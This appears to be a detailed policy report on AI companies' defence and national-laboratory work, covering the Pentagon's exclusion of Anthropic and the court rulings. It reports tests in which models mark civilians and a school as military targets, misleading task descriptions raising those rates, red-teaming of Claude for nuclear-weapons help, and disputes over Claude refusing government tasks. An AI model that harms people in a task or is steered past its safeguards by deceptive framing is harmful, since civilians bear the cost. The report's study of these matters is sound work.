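The 14 models came from eight developers. They included Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, three OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 4, xAI's Grok 4.7 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

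NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in the drone test, Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of responses to plain requests, Opus 5.5 in 71% and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that when the researchers gave a misleading description of the task, Astra's rate rose to 92% and Sonnet 5.5's rose from 36% to 82%. No classifier blocked any request in the study.

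These percentages measure willingness to mark targets, not error, because the scenes contained real military targets and a model that marked only a tank would count as willing. The models also made serious errors. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in a single scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. In the survey, most models kept reporting people after seeing casualties. Opus 5.5 stopped, but only after its reports had led to simulated strikes on four adults and two small children.

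The satellite test gives the clearest error rate. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 runs, or 69%, and OpenAI's three models never did on plain requests, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Under the misleading description, however, they marked it 9, 11 and 13 times. Their perfect score on plain requests may therefore be partly due to refusals, not only to better recognition of a school. With 32 runs, the 69% also has a wide uncertainty range, roughly 51% to 82%, and results from one site cannot show how often a model would mistake other schools.

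Vals also found that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for the later Opus 5.5. Vals connects this change with the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which no longer stresses peacefulness as the earlier version did. Opus 5.5 may also have marked more targets because it is better at interpreting images, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

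Anthropic said the examples "very clearly" broke its rules and that it bans users who do such things. It called the outcomes "not acceptable" and said it was already building more safeguards. It also said current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and pointed out that the study tested image recognition, not Claude's performance in a real operation. OpenAI said it prohibits these uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break the rules, and is developing more protections against misuse involving drones. So both companies rely partly on finding and removing offending accounts, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks.

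### How far the results apply to government models

Vals had no access to the government versions, and its results on refusals are the least likely to apply to them. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less on classified material, so it may mark targets more readily than public Claude. That could be intended, since identifying an enemy tank is ordinary work for a military customer.

Recognition errors may carry over better between the public and government versions of a model, especially where both share the same weights. A model that mistakes a school for a barracks on one network will probably do so on another if it gets the same image. But a military user should have more than the image, including maps, intelligence reports and legal advice. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy in a real weapons system or performance in US military procedures. Human checks might catch many errors,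 though existing checks did not prevent the strike in Minab.

The study is also poor evidence about the Minab strike. It tested models on sale in late 2026, while Opus 4.5, released three months before the strike, rarely marked anything in the satellite images.

### Enforcing a limit without seeing the use

A supplier can enforce some limits before delivery, without monitoring the customer afterwards. For example, it can decline to build a drone controller or to supply a model small enough to run on a weapon. Limits on how the customer uses a general model can't be enforced this way, because the same model can summarise supply reports and sort through Americans' location data.

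A supplier that cannot observe the use cannot enforce limits of this second kind by itself. It can terminate a contract only over a violation it knows about, and if it learns of one from a newspaper months later, the proof will probably be classified. Even if Anthropic had known of a violation, it could not have switched Claude off, and the model would have kept running until the Pentagon removed it.

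The clauses can still have an effect. Military lawyers read contracts, most officers follow the rules they are given, and an employee who sees a violation can report it to an inspector general or to Congress. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's two exclusions also suggests it expected the exclusions to constrain it, though it may have objected on principle to a supplier setting any limits.

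A supplier can also ask questions, but this proved risky for Anthropic. Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a Pentagon software vendor, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation, and the record does not show whether the concern was about reliability, law or ethics. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling the company a supply chain risk, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask such questions.

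An independent auditor with clearances would be a better solution. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores inside the network, and an inspector general could check the prompts behind the highest ones. The inspector general would then tell the supplier only whether the Pentagon had broken the contract. The supplier would not need to see operational secrets or be able to interrupt a mission. Only the two parties know whether OpenAI's "System Oversight" section provides for a similar audit.

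## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws at once. Until then it had not treated anything about the company, including its ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons uses, as a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. A court in California struck down one exclusion in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

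### The failed renegotiation

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records among the undisputed facts.

Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued, based on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude, that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that in mass surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

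Michael later gave a less friendly account of a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would take it to mean that an operation might have to wait for a phone call.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

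### The announcements and the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even in its marketing department.

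The formal determination followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices the next day. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

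### Two lawsuits and two interim rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. It could challenge the first designation in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco. Challenges under the second law must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

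The interim rulings already conflicted. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, which suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In a passage MeriTalk quotes, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that they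 heard argument on 19 May.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws' definitions are very similar, and the cases depended on a few words in them.

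| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Possible effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade a system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate a product or its data |
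| What it protects | National security systems | A broader range of information technology |
| Hearing the supplier first | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws the official must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

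### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacking, so it would not apply to a company that openly, even stubbornly, insists on a contract term.

The Pentagon had also changed its account of what Anthropic might do. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to installed models, and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it, and that many other technology suppliers could poison their products in the same way. In her view, Anthropic differed from those suppliers only in that the Pentagon had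 stopped trusting it.

The Pentagon also handled the procedure poorly. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he didn't do so in the six identical letters he sent to committees. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

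Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or written, the day after designating the company, that a deal was close.

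Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic make its case before acting. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with the company, though he had never withdrawn it. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

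Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under section 4713. According to passages quoted in Anthropic's rehearing petition, the majority read "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, Anthropic controls how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal can deny the government a function it wants. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk.

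Anthropic had argued that the words near "manipulate" in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant hostile conduct. The majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other statute. Lin had read that statute as requiring an adversary and subversion, and found neither, while the appeals court read the statute before it as requiring only manipulation by a person.

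The factual basis for the D.C. Circuit's ruling is weaker than its reading of the statute. The court relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. The incident in the California record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, while the Pentagon uses Claude Gov.

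The two exclusions at the centre of the dispute were only contract terms, but the majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might build such limits into Claude's design. That fear was about future versions of Claude, and Lin thought the Pentagon could deal with it by testing them.

The majority doubted that anyone can fully predict a model's behaviour. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

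The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" and avoid a slow review of every system that used Claude. It held that letting Anthropic respond later was enough, given the urgency. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth did not change his findings.

### Did the Pentagon retaliate?

Here the two courts drew different conclusions from much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority saw no causal link between the company's speech and the designation.

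The dates partly support this, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memorandum gives Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason.

The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed measures that required agencies with no role in defence to stop using Claude and contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The appeals court reviewed the narrower exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. A failed negotiation can explain that exclusion but not the broader measures, which are much better evidence of punishment.

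### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, and she did not address free speech. Under a standard rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as those before it. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would limit it to subversive or deceptive manipulation, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

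Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words show what threats it had in mind.

Henderson's reading of the list is slightly better. The list also includes "extract data," which need not be malicious, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" eight years earlier. But almost every software company arranges or controls how its product works, so if that is all "manipulate" means, the definition excludes hardly anyone.

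### Dependable supply and open disclosure

A law about reliable supply can sensibly ignore motive. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. If Claude refuses a lawful request during an attack, soldiers may die, whether a saboteur or a well-meaning company caused the refusal.

The Pentagon also had specific reasons to worry. Anthropic chooses the values it trains Claude to follow, and no test can cover every request that might come up in a war. An Anthropic executive had already questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline. Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

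The military uses much of its Claude through other companies' products, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have solved the problem. The government told Lin that it needed the designation to reach subcontractors. She replied that ordinary procurement rules can also reach subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this need in his memorandum.

The main objection is that the ruling punishes a supplier for being open. Anthropic wrote its limits into its terms, and the Pentagon worked under them for about two years. The majority relied largely on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude. A company that trained the same limits into its model without disclosing them would meet the same definition, but the Pentagon would find that harder to prove. Suppliers thus have a reason to disclose less, which would make military AI less dependable because commanders cannot plan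 around limits they don't know about.

The Pentagon's argument fully justifies replacing Claude with a model whose maker accepts the Pentagon's terms, but it is less convincing as a reason to skip the hearing that section 4713 normally requires. The Pentagon kept Claude running for months after the designation, during a war, with good reason, since removing it suddenly could have done more harm. If it could wait months to remove Claude, it could probably have waited a few days for Anthropic's answer, which would have corrected the mistaken belief that the company could switch Claude off.

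### What the ruling means for other suppliers

Every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and this counts as manipulating the product under the majority's definition. A company that accepts "all lawful purposes" is less likely to be excluded, but it still meets the definition. OpenAI says it keeps its safety training, so it could meet the definition as easily as Anthropic does. Google's promise to adjust its filters makes a dispute less likely, but it still trains Gemini and so could also meet the definition.

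A supplier's remaining protection is that the Pentagon must also find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority was deferential on both findings. A supplier could ask the Pentagon to approve in writing the limits trained into its model, which would make it harder to call them an urgent threat later. This would protect the supplier only partly, since the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions too.

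Lawyers have suggested how far the reasoning might extend. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay, and could therefore "deny" the government access. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone would count. The logistics firm probably would not, because the law concerns information technology, but the software provider fits the majority's definition well.

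Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change this reading, because the statute sends all challenges under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit.

### What contractors may do with Claude

The designation reaches a contractor through a clause in its contract, a later modification, or instructions from the agency. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report this to the government, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. In practice, the rules fall into three groups:

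- **Forbidden:** supplying or using Claude as part of the performance of a Pentagon contract that the exclusion covers.
- **Allowed:** using Claude for commercial customers or for other federal agencies, unless those agencies have rules of their own.
- **Unclear:** using Claude in a company-wide payroll or accounting system, or inside another firm's software that staff on a Pentagon contract also use.

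Programmers fall between these groups. The Justice Department told Lin that a contractor could use Claude as a general tool to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the department was describing the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since struck down, so a contractor that relied on this statement under section 4713 would be taking a risk. The uncertainty may lead some companies to drop Claude altogether, which would give the exclusion part of the effect of the wider ban that Lin blocked.

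### Use elsewhere in government

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the President's order. Lin's injunction allows them to use it again but does not require them to. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Some officials soon took an interest in Anthropic's newer models. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the California record, NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently installing an Anthropic model while others were removing the company's models.

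Lin took this cooperation as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, but the appeals court considered it too limited to matter. The cooperation is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic is hostile. It is weaker evidence of reliability in combat, because an agency can use a model to look for software flaws without depending on it in battle.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if all the measures took effect. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been more than a tenth of the $19 billion in annual revenue projected in March.

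Anthropic saw early signs of damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic made these forecasts while asking for an injunction, and it assumed that Hegseth's ban on all business would stand. Lin suspended the ban after a month, so the actual loss is probably much smaller. The appeals court cited a reported valuation of over $900 billion as a reason to doubt serious damage to Anthropic's reputation. But a valuation reflects what investors expect from the whole company, so it can rise even if the defence business disappears.

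### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists Anthropic's four arguments: that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that potentially covers every contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

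The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most software suppliers.

As of 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say petitions for full-court rehearing are generally unlikely to succeed, but they think the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

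If Anthropic wins, contractors could use Claude in Pentagon work again unless the Pentagon forbids it by other means. The Pentagon would not have to buy Claude. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gives agencies another reason to avoid suppliers that might restrict military use.

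## Work with the nuclear weapons and energy laboratories

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, nearly all of them run by contractors. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Most of the others do civilian research on subjects from particle physics to the electric grid.

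The laboratories give AI companies access to people and resources that are scarce elsewhere. OpenAI counts about 15,000 scientists there, and Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, gives a broader figure of roughly 40,000 that includes engineers, technical staff and private-sector specialists. These people can set problems whose answers are not on the internet and point out a model's errors. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Anthropic hopes Claude will draw on fifty years of the Department of Energy's research.

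The weapons laboratories also hold information that US law treats as secret from the moment it is created. A company cannot lawfully gather that information to check whether its model reveals any of it, so it needs the government's help.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

Anthropic and the NNSA began such tests in April 2024. NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet by deliberately trying to make it help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a Top Secret environment and that the pilot would continue until February 2025 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

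Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's output on weapons physics is correct, and correct output is much more dangerous than wrong output. NNSA staff can tell, but they may not be allowed to explain their assessment to the company. Anthropic could therefore learn that Claude had a problem without learning enough to fix it.

Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. If Claude was there from April, it arrived a month before GPT-4 did in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, which would support Amodei's claim to have been first. But Claude was being tested for dangers, which is a different use from helping analysts with their daily work.

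### The classifier for nuclear weapons questions

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a tool that came out of these tests, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports. It is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic and the NNSA had to build it without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. Anthropic describes the process:

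1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
4. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless.
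5. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts let the NNSA confirm or reject a label without explaining the physics behind it or seeing any real user's messages. However, the classifier was limited by the list of warning signs that the NNSA was willing to release. Anthropic could not directly build in any that were too secret to share.

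In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so the same prompts made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the weapons prompts, which means about 73% of the test prompts were about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the total was exactly 300, there were about 220 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

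Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber detections, because real misuse is rare. The test may also have been too easy, because Anthropic wrote the prompts from the same guidance it had used to build the classifier. It is unclear whether the final figures come from prompts that were not used to refine the classifier.

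Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found that real conversations were more varied than the artificial ones. It flagged some harmless conversations, including some about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the red-teamers wrote deliberately worrying prompts, and a patient spy would be less obvious. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

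Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A competitor would still have to repeat much of the work to fit the classifier to its own model and users. It is unclear whether any has done so.

### OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists uses including basic science, disease treatment, energy and protecting the power grid.

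Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network in 2025, and by August it was running o3, which OpenAI had released to the public in April. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) did not give the network's classification level or the number of users. It said that staff across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". That figure covers far more than Venado, and an application could be anything from a weapons simulation to a tool that summarises documents.

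Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and AI chips. OpenAI allowed a copy of its model to run there, although the government owns the machine, not OpenAI or its partner in the agreement, Microsoft. The laboratory gets a model that runs close to its secret data and simulations, and OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory to protect the model's weights.

OpenAI also promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in the nuclear work, and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. The promise of review could mean that OpenAI approves each nuclear use, or only that it looks at some of them. Either way, OpenAI would have some knowledge of what the model is used for, which Anthropic lacked on the Pentagon's networks.

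### The biology study at Los Alamos

Los Alamos and OpenAI had already started working together on biological risk in 2024. Many tests of this risk assess whether a model can describe a dangerous experiment. But an untrained person may fail in the laboratory even with perfect instructions, because the work depends on skills normally learned through practice. The two organisations wanted to measure whether a model could make up for that lack of skill.

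OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research fund, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). The researchers originally planned to use GPT-4o with video and audio. Volunteers found these distracting, and the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers switched to o1 and text.

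*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the final version. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over about three days, each had to insert a loop of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (from which the body makes insulin), and prepare a sample for checking.

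On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished the whole task, compared with one of the five without it. This is weak evidence that the model helped, because if it made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the total with o1 rose to four. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the group without it, but they describe only one additional success, which would make two.

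Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so some successes do not show what the person could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot, too small for statistically significant results, and conclude that the task was too easy to reveal much difference between the groups. Los Alamos was less cautious in its own summary five months before the paper, writing that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

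A much larger trial has since weakened the case for a strong effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that access to AI did not significantly improve the 153 participants' ability to complete the tasks, though it brought modest gains at intermediate stages. It also cites a study of work done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. AI seems to have helped novices much more with analysis than with handling samples. But both laboratory studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how much current models would help.

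### Claude at Livermore and the 1,000-scientist session

In July 2025, Anthropic expanded access to Claude from a pilot to all of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, about 10,000 scientists and other staff. Anthropic listed uses in fusion, materials science, computational biology and 3D printing, and at the centre that predicts how radioactive, chemical or biological releases spread through the air. About 3,200 employees had seen a demonstration of Claude at an event in March.

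The 10,000 figure counts people who could use Claude, not those who did. The classification level is also unclear. Livermore received Claude for Enterprise, a commercial product with added security features such as audit logs. Anthropic wrote only that teams could share ideas "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", which does not state that the product was approved for secret data.

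OpenAI and Anthropic also took part in the department's 1,000 Scientist AI Jam in February 2025. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried the models on problems from their own fields, assessed the answers and gave the companies structured feedback. Anthropic brought Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that week. OpenAI has described the session twice without giving any scores. The scientists learned what the models could do, but the companies probably benefited more, because hiring a thousand specialists to explain a model's mistakes would be expensive.

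### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. On 18 December, the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the 24 organisations with memoranda of understanding.

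These memoranda committed the companies to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information and discussing later agreements. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership on energy, biology and scientific productivity, but said only that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers.

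Firmer offers came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promised:

- $4 million of access to its programming agent, Codex, for about 2,000 researchers, or $2,000 each;
- $3 million of model use for two large projects, one on superconductors that work at higher temperatures and one on which scientific problems AI can already solve from existing knowledge;
- up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million;
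- its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for selected laboratory researchers.

The priced parts were worth at most $14.5 million to the researchers. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that on 8 October, OpenAI pledged $200 million to the mission, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. Eleven companies, not including xAI, pledged $2.4 billion in total, of which $1 billion came from Nvidia.

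OpenAI's pledge equals the most it could receive under its Pentagon prototype contract. The pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, which cost the companies less than list price to provide, and nothing if researchers don't use them. The companies can also expect some of these researchers to become paying customers.

Researchers are supposed to reach the models through a shared platform. In July, the Energy Department demonstrated a "Model Access Gateway" where researchers can choose a model and start work without a separate purchase. This could prevent the dependence on a single supplier that the Pentagon had with Claude. But FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the demonstration was a recorded video, shown after several delays, and that the director of one laboratory was still looking forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

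### Nuclear weapons work and the companies' rules

Genesis also includes work on weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes a project in which the Pentagon and the NNSA will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. It is not clear whether they will use models from any of the four companies.

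OpenAI's policies still banned weapons development when it signed the Los Alamos agreement. OpenAI described the nuclear work there as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing weapons and materials. Los Alamos named the aging of plutonium as one subject of the work, which matters because the US relies on old warheads and no longer tests them with nuclear explosions. Keeping an existing warhead reliable is arguably not weapons development, but designing a new part for one is. OpenAI's July 2026 principles, which omit the ban on weapons development, appeared two weeks before the new project.

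Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile with its rules. The exceptions it announced in 2024 kept the restriction on designing weapons. Yet Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence first among the research areas Claude would support at Livermore, and included nuclear simulations in the data Claude could analyse. A reader of the policy could not have predicted what Claude would do at a weapons laboratory. This does not prove that Anthropic broke its policy, because deterrence research includes safety and maintenance, and Anthropic can tailor its terms for a government customer.

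### Anthropic's laboratory work after the ban

Claude was available throughout Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026 (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The order gave agencies six months to make the change, so the review did not have to mean an immediate shutdown.

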